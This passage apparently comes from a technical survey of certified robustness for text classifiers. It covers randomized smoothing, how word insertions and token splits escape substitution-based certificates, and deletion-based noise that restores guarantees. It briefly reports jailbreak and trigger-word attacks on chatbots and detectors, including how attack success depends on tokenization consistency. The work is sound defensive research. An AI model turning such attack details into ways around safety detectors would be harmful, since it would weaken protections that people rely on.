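*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) acknowledges that the usual certificate does not apply directly to its method, and adds a memory to the classifier to restore the guarantee. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level may depend on the input if it stays constant throughout the certified region. Its method therefore requires certifying both the noise level and the label, and the total failure probability must account for both certifications.

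Zeng and colleagues apply input-dependent noise to text by masking words more often when a language model gives them low probability. Against one synonym attack on film reviews, this raised accuracy from 12.9% to 23.4%. They used it only in attack tests, and their certificate for uniform masking does not extend to it.

### Insertions that shift later words

An L0 budget compares two texts position by position, so one inserted word can use up the whole budget:

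| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | the | film | was | never | dull |
| Altered | truly | the | film | was | never |

The attacker adds one word, and the system cuts the last one to keep the length fixed. All five positions now differ, so a certificate for up to four changes does not apply.

Zhang and colleagues describe a standard preparation step that pads short texts and cuts long ones to a fixed length. After this step, an insertion looks like a large set of substitutions. Checking that the lengths match will not catch this, so a test program should count the differences in the text to which the noise is applied.

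In some of *RobustMask*'s attack tests, the attacker inserts trigger words at the beginning of a document and removes the same length from the end, which the paper calls a "word replacement" attack. A two-word trigger in a 58-word passage changes the word at nearly every position, so these attacks lie outside a budget of two substitutions. The results still measure how the defence performs against them.

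The jailbreak framework with the misprinted condition likewise counts insertions and deletions in its L0 budget, although its theorem covers only substitutions.

Zeng and colleagues suggest handling insertions by adding a blank symbol to the clean text wherever the attacker inserts a word. The two texts then line up, but the certificate applies to the clean text with the blank in it. The p for that text may differ from the measured p, and the defender does not know where the blank belongs. Zeng and colleagues say their method cannot certify against deletions.

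Noise that deletes words solves the problem, because removing an inserted word also removes the shift it caused. *RS-Del* proves that its bound for r substitutions also holds for any mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. The bound is p − 1 + m^r, where m is the deletion probability. With m = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.85 after one substitution, 0.855 after one insertion and 0.944 after one deletion.

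### Budgets in tokens, results in words

A long word may take several tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and "delightful" into "de", "light" and "ful". Replacing one word with the other changes three tokens, so a certificate for changes to at most two tokens does not cover this one-word replacement.

If the new word has a different number of tokens than the old one, all later tokens shift. Even an extra space can have a large effect. Chen and colleagues' attack on chatbots succeeded 88.0% of the time when they kept the tokens consistent between the search and the final test, and 9.3% when they did not. Their certificates count token substitutions, so the average of 2.02 for the GPT-4o detector refers to tokens, not words.

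*CERT-ED* avoids the confusion by defining the attacker's budget with a separate tokenizer. In its experiments, this tokenizer splits text at spaces, and the noise deletes whole words before the model's own tokenizer runs. The model's tokenizer is then part of the base classifier, and the certified radius is measured in words.
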